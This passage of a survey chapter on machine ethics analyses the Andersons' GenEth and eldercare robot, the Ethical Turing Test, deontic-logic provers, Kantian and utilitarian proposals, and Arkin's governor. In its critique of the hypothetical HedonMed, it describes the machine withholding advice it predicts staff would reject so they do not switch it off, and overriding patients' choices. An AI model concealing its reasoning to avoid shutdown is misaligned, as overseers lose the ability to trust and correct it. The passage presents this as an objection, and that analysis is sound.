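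EthEl used MedEthEx's principle, but the Andersons later derived one specifically for medication reminders. According to Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. It is at least 1 better on preventing harm.
2. It is at least 3 better on benefit.
3. It is no more than 1 worse on preventing harm, no more than 3 worse on benefit and no more than 1 worse on respect for autonomy.

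Suppose a patient refuses a pill at eight in the morning. If he waits, he loses a little benefit now and will come to some harm by noon. At eight, notifying the nurse scores the same as not notifying on preventing harm, 2 higher on benefit and 2 lower on autonomy, so it meets none of the conditions. Not notifying meets the third, so the robot leaves him alone. At noon, notifying scores 2 higher on preventing harm. It now meets the first condition, and not notifying no longer meets the third, so the robot tells the nurse.

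These are three of MedEthEx's four clauses, with the same minimums. The missing clause made a fully autonomous refusal final, whatever the harm. The reminder grades autonomy only from −1 to 1, so it cannot record that one refusal is more autonomous than another. If a patient refuses a life-saving drug because of his long-standing religion, under MedEthEx his decision stands, but the reminder notifies the nurse. Notifying the nurse may well be right, since it is much milder than pressing the patient to change his mind, but the nurse then has to recognise what kind of refusal it is.

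### GenEth

MedEthEx began with three duties taken from Beauchamp and Childress. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that starts with none and is meant for ethicists rather than patients. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, she says which action is right, names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and grades how far each feature is present in or absent from each action. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to maximise or minimise it, and learns a principle in the same form as MedEthEx's, a set of clauses with minimum duty differentials.

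The program infers a duty's direction from the verdict. If a feature is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, there is a duty to maximise it, and in the opposite cases a duty to minimise it. If applied literally, this rule gets the direction wrong whenever one duty outweighs another. In Ross's accident case, the right act is to stop and help, and the feature "keeps a promise" is present only in the wrong act, so the rule would produce a duty to keep as few promises as possible. GenEth shows the ethicist the duties for confirmation, and presumably she would correct this one. But then her own knowledge of the duty would determine its direction, rather than the verdict.

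GenEth's treatment of contradictions is more useful. If two cases have the same grades but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the grades don't record. The ethicist then has to name a new feature or use a wider range of degrees. MedEthEx's training cases would have contradicted each other if the team had graded the man who denies his cancer only on lost benefit. GenEth would detect the contradiction, and an ethicist could resolve it by adding preventable harm as a separate feature.

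Trouble can also arise without an exact match, because each clause sets only minimums. A clause that covers one pair of actions therefore also covers any pair whose differentials are all at least as high. If the ethicist says that the first pair is in the right order and the second isn't, no principle of this form can fit both verdicts.

The method can't show which verdicts are mistaken. An ethicist who wrongly judged one of two identical cases could remove the contradiction by inventing a difference between them. The Andersons think the program is useful when ethicists disagree, because it shows whether they named different features, graded them differently or weighed them differently.

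### When should a car take over?

Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that can take control from its driver. The driver is speeding, leaving her lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take over or leave her in control. They use six cases, with these differentials between the right action and the wrong one:

| Case | Right action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing imminent harm to people |
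|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave her | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. She weaves in and out of her lane with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. She is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave her | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. She brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
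| 5. She is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. She hasn't braked for a person in front of the car | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

In case 2, for example, taking over scores 1 for staying in lane and not taking over scores −1, so the differential is 2. Some of the grades are odd. The car behind in case 4 is graded as twice as much harm as running into the person in case 6. This doesn't affect the final principle, because it never requires a difference of more than 1.

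Like MedEthEx's team, GenEth makes a negative example from each case by reversing the signs of its differentials. The ethicist enters case 1 with just the first three duties, so its differentials are (0, 0, 2) and those of its negative are (0, 0, −2). GenEth begins with a clause whose minimums are all −2, the lowest possible, so it covers both. GenEth then raises the minimum for autonomy to −1, which excludes the negative.

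Case 2 is (0, 2, −2) and its negative is (0, −2, 2). To exclude the new negative, GenEth also sets a minimum of −1 for staying in lane. But the clause no longer covers case 2 itself, which scores −2 on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds a second clause whose only requirement is at least 1 on staying in lane.

Case 3 brings in the last two duties but requires no change, because the first clause already covers it and excludes its negative. The negative of case 4, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), does get through the first clause. GenEth blocks it with a minimum of −3 for preventing harm, and adds a third clause to cover case 4, requiring at least 1 on preventing collision. After all six cases, the principle has five parts. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

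1. It is at least 1 better on staying in lane.
2. It is at least 1 better on preventing collision.
3. It is at least 1 better on preventing imminent harm.
4. It is at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing imminent harm.
5. It is no more than 1 worse on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

This principle covers all six cases and none of their negatives. Anderson and Anderson take it to mean that staying in lane matters and that cars should avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless speeding might save a life. They warn that six cases are too few for a real car and expect further cases to refine the principle.

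Some of it is an accident of the method. The second clause isn't needed to cover the training cases, because only case 4 satisfies it and the third clause covers case 4 too. The fourth clause also goes well beyond its evidence. In case 5 the driver is far over the limit, but if being slightly over counts as −1 and obeying it as 1, the clause also has the car take over from someone who is slightly over.

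### Each action preferable to the other

Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a parked car, and the automated control could keep her in her lane only by hitting it. Taking over is 2 better on staying in lane, so it is preferable under the first clause. But leaving her in control is 2 better on preventing collision, so it is preferable under the second. Her autonomy also favours leaving her in control, but neither clause includes it.

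If we replace the parked car with a pedestrian, the third clause favours letting the driver swerve, but the first still favours steering back into the lane because it sets no minimum for harm to people.

The principle's clauses conflict even when the driver is staying in her lane and is about to hit an empty cardboard box. The second clause favours taking over because that prevents the collision. The fifth favours leaving her in control because it sets no minimum for collisions and leaving her in control is at least as good in every other respect.

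Anderson and Anderson say that a principle defines a transitive relation between actions, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. The relation is supposed to sort actions into ranked groups, with equally good actions in the same group. So a pair in which each action is preferable to the other would have to count as a tie. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) take this view in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, saying that when one clause favours one action and a different clause favours the other, neither is preferable and there is no ethical justification for choosing between them. Treating the pair as a tie removes the contradiction, but still allows the car to steer back towards the pedestrian.

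Treating such pairs as ties doesn't make the relation transitive either. Consider three actions with these grades, equal on the speed limit and on harm:

| Action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A is better than B on staying in lane but worse on preventing collision, so they tie. B and C also tie, because C is better on staying in lane and B is better on preventing collision. But C is better than A on all three duties, and the principle ranks C above A. The three actions therefore can't be sorted into groups of equally good actions, since A and C would both have to be in the same group as B.

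More training cases would remove particular ties. For example, if an ethicist entered the pedestrian case, GenEth would have to restrict the first clause. But the program checks its principle only against the cases it has and their negatives, so the learning procedure doesn't ensure that the principle will be consistent about pairs of actions nobody has entered.

A weighted sum can't have this problem, because it gives each action a single total and totals can always be ranked. Weights also fit the six driving cases, so the example doesn't require clauses. If preventing collision, staying in lane and preventing harm each have a weight of 2, and autonomy and the speed limit each have a weight of 1, the right action gets the higher total every time. With the same weights, the car would let the driver swerve and would brake for the cardboard box. However, the six cases barely constrain the weight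 of preventing collision, so a different choice could change the verdict on the box.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine is intelligent by comparing its answers with a person's. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compares a program's choices in ethical dilemmas with an ethicist's. The program passes if a "significant number" of the choices match, though the Andersons set no threshold.

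They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and the driving dilemma. Seventeen of the questions came from GenEth's training cases and eleven were new. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four disagreed with it 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, so they agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. That is still well above the rate expected from guessing between two options, which is about half.

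The training questions test whether other ethicists share the verdicts GenEth learned from. This improves on MedEthEx, whose four answers had no such check, although five people are a small sample. GenEth's principle has to reproduce its training verdicts, so the eleven new questions are the better test of whether it generalises. One of the new questions is about a driver who is mildly exceeding the speed limit.

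Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on each of the 28 questions, which they take to show a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, so the 17 dissenting answers fell on the other 11. Each of those 11 had one or two dissenters, because three would have been a majority against the system. Five questions must therefore have had one dissenter and six must have had two. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four ethicists from outside the project were evenly divided on those six questions, which made up more than a fifth of the test.

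The most disputed area was whether to challenge a patient's refusal, although the Andersons had chosen medicine partly for the agreement among its ethicists. They now say that a machine is unlikely to handle this dilemma because it is so ethically sensitive, and that the clearer agreement in the other three areas is encouraging.

They think the result would improve if the questions reflected the relevant ethical features "more pointedly". It probably would, but much of the difficulty of a real dilemma lies in noticing what matters, and ethicists taking the test would only have to weigh features already pointed out to them. The answers also don't show whether an ethicist who agreed with the system did so for the same reason. Moor preferred to judge robots by their justifications, which a multiple-choice test doesn't examine.

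### A robot that ranks its actions

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018; print edition 2019), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz used the method to control a robot in both simulated and physical form. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) had counted only two efforts that had given robots a set of moral principles, the Andersons' and its own authors'.

The robot has six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication and bring it to him, engage him if he has been still for too long, warn him that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go to a position where it looks for new tasks. GenEth and the project's ethicist produced seven duties:

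- honour commitments
- maintain readiness, which mostly concerns the battery
- minimise harm to the patient
- maximise good to the patient
- minimise non-interaction
- respect autonomy
- prevent persistent immobility

The Andersons include the second of these duties, odd as it may seem, because they argue that even a choice such as staying awake instead of sleeping uses energy and shortens the machine's life. The choice therefore has an ethical side, in their view, and belongs in the same comparison as the machine's other actions.

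Liao and colleagues describe how the robot decides. It first reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low and whether the patient has refused his medication. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about those facts, then grades every action on every duty. A learning program built this tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. The robot then sorts the six actions with its learned principle and carries out the one that comes first. It therefore uses the principle to choose the best action available, whereas many safety rules only forbid bad ones.

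In one of their examples, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded him, he has refused, and the battery is full. None of the actions affects non-interaction or immobility, and the grades on the other duties are these, in the order in which the robot ranks the actions:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
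| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning beats notifying because it violates autonomy less and is equal on everything else. It beats seeking a task under the seventh of the principle's ten clauses, which makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 better on avoiding harm, no more than 1 worse on commitments, no more than 2 worse on doing good, and no worse on preventing immobility. Warning is 2 better on avoiding harm and 2 worse on doing good, so it just qualifies.

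The ranking changes with the situation. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) give another set of grades in which reminding the patient is the only action that honours a commitment. The robot chooses to remind the patient, even though seeking a task would do more good.

### A circle of preferences

Both rankings seem reasonable, but the robot's ten clauses don't guarantee a ranking at all. Consider three actions that differ only on readiness and doing good:

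| Action | Readiness | Doing good |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 |

The fourth clause allows an action to be up to 3 worse on readiness if it is at least 1 better on doing good and no worse on the other duties. This makes A preferable to B, and B to C. The ninth clause allows an action to be up to 2 worse on doing good if it is at least 3 better on readiness and no worse on the other duties. C is 4 better than A on readiness and 2 worse on doing good, so C is preferable to A. No clause supports the opposite preference for any of these pairs, so none is a tie. Each action is less preferable than one of the others, so the robot has no best choice. A sorting program would still put one of them first, but which one could depend on the order of comparison.

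The circle arises because the clauses have thresholds. Under the principle, B is preferable to C, and A to B, because in each case a gain of 1 point of good outweighs a loss of 2 points of readiness. But a gain of 2 points of good does not outweigh a loss of 4 points of readiness, so C is preferable to A.

The situations that Liao and colleagues tabulate contain no such circle, and the robot may never encounter one. Their second example does contain a tie. The robot's sensors indicate that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. Liao and colleagues add rules for such conflicts. A low reading counts against a full one, but a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. This raises charging's grade for readiness from 1 to 2. Charging is then 3 higher than seeking a task on readiness and 2 lower on doing good, which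 exactly satisfies the ninth clause, while seeking a task satisfies the fourth, so the two actions tie. Liao and colleagues overlook this because they say that the comparisons are the same as when the battery was full. The tie doesn't change what the robot does, because warning the patient is preferable to both actions.

### Explaining a choice

Anderson and Anderson propose that a system should explain a choice by first identifying the clause that made one action preferable to another. It should then find the training cases that led to the clause and use them to support the choice by analogy. If a car took control because its driver was weaving between lanes, it could cite the first clause of the driving principle, then case 2 and the ethicists who had agreed on it. GenEth already keeps the records this requires, and displays a graph that links cases to their features, duties and clauses.

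Liao and colleagues say that the existing version of the eldercare robot can't explain its actions because much of what it uses to decide is only implicit in the program. They propose treating each action as the conclusion of an argument, which another action can defeat if some clause of the principle ranks it higher. In the first example, the argument for charging fails because the seventh clause ranks warning higher. Under that clause, avoiding some harm to the patient is better than keeping the battery ready, even if it somewhat reduces his autonomy. The explanation leaves out the duty to do good because both actions violate it equally. The argument for warning succeeds because no other action defeats it.

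Liao and colleagues leave the second stage, linking the principle to the cases it was derived from, for future work. Their explanation also starts from the grades, so a nurse could learn that warning the patient ranked highest because it scored 1 for avoiding harm, but she would have to ask the project's ethicist why it scored 1.

Citing a clause is also weak support for a choice when another clause favours the opposite choice. The first clause of the car's principle favours steering back into its lane, which would hit the pedestrian, while the third favours letting the driver swerve.

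## Rules and single principles against duties, 2005 to 2018

GenEth generalised from six cases to a clause that a car should steer back towards a pedestrian to stay in its lane. No ethicist had told it this, and none of the six cases exposed the problem. Designers of rule-based machines work in the opposite order. They write down what the machine must and must not do, then, before anyone switches it on, try to prove that it will comply. AAAI (2005), the association of AI researchers that organised the symposium where the field took shape, lists contributions on deontological ethics, deontic logic and a utilitarian robot, so the Andersons had rivals from the beginning.

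### Asimov's three laws

Isaac Asimov introduced the best-known rules for robots in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Read literally, the laws form a strict ranking, so even the smallest breach of a higher law is worse than any breach of a lower one.

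Asimov didn't always read the Three Laws literally. In "Runaround", an engineer on Mercury casually tells a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers had strengthened its Third Law, which tells it to protect itself. Speedy retreats when it gets close to the pool and approaches again when it is farther away, so it circles at the distance where the order and self-protection are equally strong. It stops only when the engineer's partner walks into danger and the First Law takes over. Laws weighted in this way are more like Ross's duties than like a ranking.

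Susan Anderson argued in a paper for the 2005 symposium that Asimov's laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. Her example is Andrew, the robot hero of his story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Two bullies plan to make Andrew take himself apart, and he would have to obey, because the laws rank obedience above self-protection. The laws make a robot like Andrew a slave if he has moral standing. Even if he has none, people shouldn't treat him this way, because, as Kant argued about cruelty to animals, it hardens us towards each other.

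Her argument concerns what people may do to a robot, but strictly ranking the laws is also bad for the robot's patients. Suppose a competent woman refuses a pill because she would rather put up with a mild headache. Leaving her alone allows some harm, which breaks the First Law. The Second Law requires the robot to obey her order to go away, but the First Law takes priority, so the robot has to keep pressing her. The ranking doesn't help when the First Law conflicts with itself, as it does whenever an injection hurts a patient now to prevent an illness later.

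### Proving that an action is permitted

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that we can prove permissible. The proofs use deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. In its standard form, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. An action is permissible if it isn't obligatory to refrain from it, so "*p* is permissible" becomes ¬O¬*p*, where ¬ means "not". One axiom states that if *p* is obligatory, its opposite isn't. Let *r* stand for "the patient receives her pain relief". A proof that giving it is permissible takes three lines:

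1. O*r* (from the hospital's ethical code)
2. O*r* → ¬O¬*r* (from the axiom)
3. ¬O¬*r* (from 1 and 2)

Standard deontic logic doesn't express who has to act, so Bringsjord and colleagues used a logic of Horty's that can state that a particular agent ought to see to something. The designers choose an ethical code and translate it into this logic. They add general facts about time and events, and local ones such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to establish what the robot may do. If it can't, the robot suspends its action and people work out the answer.

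The demonstration takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then fourteen years away. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. Another looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | Life support | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
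| Harsh | switch it off | no instruction |
| Harsher | switch it off | delay it |
| Kind | no instruction | don't delay it |
| Kindest | keep it on | don't delay it |

Bringsjord and colleagues used the system to find which code guarantees the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug on time. Only the kindest code guarantees this. The kind code isn't enough, because nothing in it stops the first robot from switching off the life support. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their strict obligations.

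The hospital gets a guarantee that the robot will obey its code. The kindest code protects the first patient because someone wrote into it that the robot ought to protect her. Bringsjord and colleagues take no side between ethical theories, and would let a hospital apply utilitarianism to doses of painkillers and a deontological theory to mercy killing. People supply all the ethics, and if they choose the harsh code, the robot will provably follow it.

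Conflicts are more difficult. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation (*s*). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to (*t*). If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell her that. And in fact he doesn't perform it. This could happen in any hospital, but standard deontic logic turns it into a contradiction:

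1. O*s*
2. O(*s* → *t*)
3. ¬*s* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*s*
5. O*t* (from 1 and 2)
6. O¬*t* (from 3 and 4)

The axiom rules out having both 5 and 6. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "prove" that switching off life support is permissible. Calling a human when the prover reaches no verdict doesn't help, because the prover can now derive every verdict. The team was working on logics that can handle such cases.

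Ross can describe a conflict between duties without contradiction, because having a prima facie duty to do something doesn't by itself mean you ought to do it. A logic for his theory would need separate symbols for prima facie duties and for what you ought to do.

### Powers's Kantian machine

Kant's ethics seems to offer a way to derive the moral code itself from logic, so that nobody has to write a list of rules beforehand. The philosopher Thomas Powers explored this idea in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). His machine would take the maxim behind a proposed action, suppose that everyone acted on it, and check for a contradiction. The result would show whether the action was forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

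Powers found that such a test may forbid only the most obvious contradictions. Consider Kant's man who borrows money on a promise he won't keep. "Everyone in need of money makes false promises" is consistent. It conflicts with the man's plan only if we add that people would stop believing such promises and that nobody lends to people they disbelieve. Powers suggested giving the machine extra maxims and "buttressing" rules, but someone has to write them, and they have exceptions. For example, a pawnbroker lends to people he doesn't believe.

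Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three versions of the test. The first uses plain deduction from facts. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion, so a maxim could hold by default and lapse in special circumstances. In the third, the machine builds a coherent set of maxims and revises it roughly as people revise their beliefs.

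When a new maxim contradicts an old one, the last version has to reject one of them. The Andersons asked what reason there could be to keep the old one, other than that it came first. If the older maxim always won, a robot that had accepted "keep your promises" before it considered "help people in distress" would keep its promise and drive past the accident in Ross's example. Powers recognised that the machine would need rules of priority, but the test for contradictions doesn't supply them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that Powers discussed all three versions in the abstract and implemented none.

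### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed a rule-based "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor can veto attacks that other software proposes. Its constraints come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Governments and commanders have already agreed on these, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a moral theory.

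The constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then looks for a weapon and a firing position that would achieve the aim with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if it finds no acceptable option. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters are a legitimate target, but a prohibition protects the cemetery, so the aircraft does not fire.

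A prohibition therefore always overrides an obligation, and the robot can always comply by doing nothing. This suits a weapon, since firing wrongly is usually worse than wrongly holding fire, but a governor that can only veto actions would let a care robot stand by while a patient deteriorated. The Andersons' eldercare robot instead compares all six of its actions and can rank inaction last. The governor also depends on the software that identifies fighters and cemeteries. If that software mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the rules may allow the attack.

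### Do "needed exceptions" beg the question?

The Andersons argue for prima facie duties on the grounds that they allow "needed exceptions" to theories that consider only consequences or only rights. Lucas and Comstock reply in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that this begs the question. People do make exceptions to utilitarianism in everyday life, for example by refusing to kill one patient to save several others. But the two sides disagree about whether these exceptions are right, so the Andersons can't simply count them as evidence against the theory.

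Lucas and Comstock defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. The theory is hedonistic because it holds that happiness is the only thing good in itself, and satisficing because an act needs only to be good enough. They count an act as good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. Their preprint ends, however, by giving machines a duty to produce "the greatest good", which is far more demanding. They argue from two premises, that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as people. To defend the second premise, they ask what extra duty a machine could have. The only one they find at all plausible is a duty always to defer to human judgement, which they reject because people are prejudiced.

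They imagine a successor to EthEl called HedonMed. It would start from the same expert verdicts and at first give much the same advice. As it gathered information, it would calculate further and, on rare occasions, override a patient's choice for the sake of her welfare. When it lacked time or information, it would use rules of thumb. This follows R. M. Hare, who thought we should obey ordinary moral rules in daily life and calculate consequences only when we can think carefully. On this view, Ross's duties are useful habits that better information could eventually replace.

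The Andersons' texts suggest that they treat the exceptions as evidence against act utilitarianism rather than assuming it is false. They test a theory against cases on which ethicists agree, and they think act utilitarianism fails that test. Lucas and Comstock can't easily reject such evidence, because they too think a moral theory should begin with considered judgements. The abstract of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also recommends their theory for giving "intuitively correct" verdicts in well-established cases. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a calculation later contradicts a judgement that still seems right. The Andersons would revise the principle, whereas HedonMed would follow the calculation.

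The abstract also notes that both approaches reach the same verdict about the eldercare robot, but a case on which they agree can't show which is better. MedEthEx's religious patient, who refuses an antibiotic that would save his life, is a better test. MedEthEx accepts his refusal whatever the harm. HedonMed would compare the years of happiness he would lose with his distress at having someone override his beliefs, and might well override them. Lucas and Comstock set aside patients' religious views as too difficult to address, so they don't discuss the kind of case on which the theories are most likely to disagree.

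Another fault is that HedonMed has a decisive reason to withhold advice if it calculates that the staff would find the advice so inhumane that they would switch the machine off. The staff would then hear only what the machine predicted they would tolerate, and couldn't tell what it had really calculated. Anyone can read the Andersons' principles, though those may be wrong too.

### The stolen watch

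Hooker and Kim also want a machine ethics that doesn't depend on experts' intuitions, but they start from Kant. They argue that an action, unlike a mere movement, has reasons, and therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They call this an action plan, and it is easy to program. For them the programmer is the moral agent, and she must work out which plans she may ethically give the machine. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they later turned to machines that are themselves autonomous, and argued that ethics constrains an autonomous agent from within.

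Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display case because he would like a new one and can get away with taking it. If these reasons justify the theft for him, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. But if everyone with the same reasons stole a watch, the shop would lock its watches away and install security systems, and he could no longer get away with it. He can't rationally believe that his reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them, so his plan fails the test.

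Hooker and Kim state the test in modal logic. A plan "if *C*, do *A*" is generalisable for an agent *a* only if

◇P( *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)) )

The expression in brackets means that the reasons apply to *a*, *a* performs the action, and everyone to whom the reasons apply does the same. P means that this is physically possible, and ◇ means that *a* can rationally believe it.

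A thief might add details to his reasons until hardly anyone else shared them. Hooker and Kim therefore require him to state his reasons as generally as he holds them. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss. If he would also use it to collect his children on time, his real reason is that it's important to be on time. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down on the misuse of sirens.

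Whether a plan passes the test can depend on how we state the reasons for it. Suppose a nurse eats at two o'clock because she wants a quiet lunch and the canteen is empty then. If everyone who wanted a quiet lunch ate at two, the canteen would be full, so her plan fails the test, though she has done nothing wrong. Her defender can restate the plan as eating whenever the canteen is quietest, which everyone could do by spreading their lunches over the day. The restated plan seems right, but someone had to notice that the first version was wrong. Hooker and Kim leave identifying the proper plans to people.

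### Autonomy as freedom from interference

For Hooker and Kim, an agent violates someone's autonomy by interfering with her action plans, for example through coercion or injury. Suppose you plan to cross the road to catch a bus if no cars are coming. Someone who pulls you back violates your autonomy if the road is clear, but not if a car is coming and you can't hear his warning, because you never planned to cross in front of a car. Hooker and Kim again base the principle on the claim that reasons are universal. Someone who adopts a plan that interferes with other people's plans is, in effect, proposing rules for everyone that can't all operate together.

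This explains why a nurse may go back to the patient who wrongly thinks the treatment will leave her unable to walk. She plans to refuse a treatment that would do that, and this one wouldn't. But the same reasoning would also allow the nurse to inject her by force, because he would be acting in circumstances to which her plan doesn't apply, like the man who pulls you away from the car. The theory forbids the injection only if she also plans to let nobody treat her without consent. Most patients presumably have such a plan, but a machine would need to know that.

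Hooker and Kim apply the principle to a reminder system. A patient won't take a medicine at the prescribed time. Missing it does him no harm, but taking it would make him more comfortable. The Andersons think the system should not notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying doesn't stop the patient doing anything he plans to do. He may prefer that nobody knows, but they don't count a preference as a plan. Their third principle is to choose the plan that does the most good among those that pass the other two tests. They assume that notifying does more good here, so by their criteria the system should notify.

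They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges if the system notifies. Now the system may notify only if he gave informed consent beforehand, for instance on entering the institution. Staff should discuss the consequences with him, not just hand him papers to sign, and he must have a realistic alternative to agreeing.

This is a more precise account of autonomy than a number between −2 and 2, and it's reasonable to deny that a message to a nurse coerces anyone. But the account leaves out privacy. In the demonstration video of the home robot, a relative watches the woman over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. If this doesn't interfere with any of her plans, then on this account it doesn't violate her autonomy, and something else would have to explain what is wrong with it.

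Hooker and Kim also write as if MedEthEx had discovered its principle for medication reminders. The principle came from cases of refused treatment, and the Andersons later derived a different one for reminders. The mix-up doesn't affect the verdict, since both principles imply leaving this patient alone. But Hooker and Kim grade notifying at −2 for autonomy, a grade MedEthEx used only for forcing treatment on someone. This makes the Andersons' view look stranger than it is.

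### Would autonomy have to be worth −10,001?

Hooker and Kim object more generally to grading autonomy. A company could satisfy the media and raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager unjustly accused of fraud. She would go to prison, and ten thousand stockholders would each gain one unit of benefit. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons' system would have to grade the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. If there were only one stockholder, −2 would be enough. But her autonomy shouldn't become more valuable because more people would profit from violating it.

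This is a good objection to any program that adds up duty scores using fixed weights, but the Andersons' learned principles don't add them up. Under those principles, a high score on one duty can't make up for falling below a clause's minimum on another.

Suppose we extend MedEthEx's principle to cover the manager and grade only benefit and autonomy, as Hooker and Kim do. With ten thousand stockholders, refusing to lie might be 4 worse on benefit and 4 better on autonomy. That satisfies the first clause, which requires only a gain of at least 3 on autonomy. Lying satisfies no clause, because it is 4 worse on autonomy and no clause allows a loss of more than 2 on that duty. With one stockholder, the difference in benefit might shrink to 2, but the autonomy grades and the verdict would stay the same. The misunderstanding is common, and Dyoub and colleagues also describe MedEthEx and EthEl as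 choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum.

Part of the objection still holds, since the clause that protects the manager depends on the verdicts the ethicists happened to give. If they had supplied a case in which a large benefit justified a grave violation of autonomy, the program would have learned a clause that permits some such violations. The scale can also give large benefits too little weight. It stops at 2, so if saving one life scores 2, saving ten thousand can't score more, even when it requires only a minor intrusion.

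Hooker and Kim's theory forbids the company to frame the manager, no matter how many people would profit, and this prohibition doesn't depend on training cases. The theory runs into difficulty when every option interferes with someone. If a car must hit one of two pedestrians, both options violate autonomy. The principle of doing the most good can't settle which to take, because it applies only to options that have passed the other tests.

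### What a proof guarantees

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives an example of why people want firm rules. A hospital robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate him but not to reach its charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely later. If it maximises expected benefit, it may leave him and go to recharge. Baum and colleagues think people who saw this would stop trusting the robot, and that designers can't prevent every such case by adjusting its rewards. Baum and colleagues want explicit, ranked principles that rule out certain actions in advance.

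A principle learned from cases gives less assurance, because its verdict on a new pair of actions may surprise the people who trained it. But learned principles can be checked by proof, as hand-written rules can. GenEth's principles are also short logical rules, so a theorem prover could search them for pairs in which each action is preferable to the other, and for circles like the one in the eldercare robot's clauses. MedEthEx has only eighteen possible cases, which a person can check in an afternoon. A hospital could derive its principle from ethicists' verdicts and still test it for contradictions before using the machine with patients.

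A proof assumes that its starting description of the situation is correct. A robot can prove that it may accept a competent patient's refusal, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular frightened patient is competent. A strict rule also fixes the answer before anyone knows how much will be at stake. If Baum and colleagues forbid their robot to leave a patient who needs resuscitation, it will stay with him until its battery is empty, even if both other patients will almost certainly need resuscitation within the hour. The staff can prove in advance that the robot will do this, but some of them will still think it wrong.

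## Whether ethicists agree, and whether their agreement is evidence, 2011 to 2026

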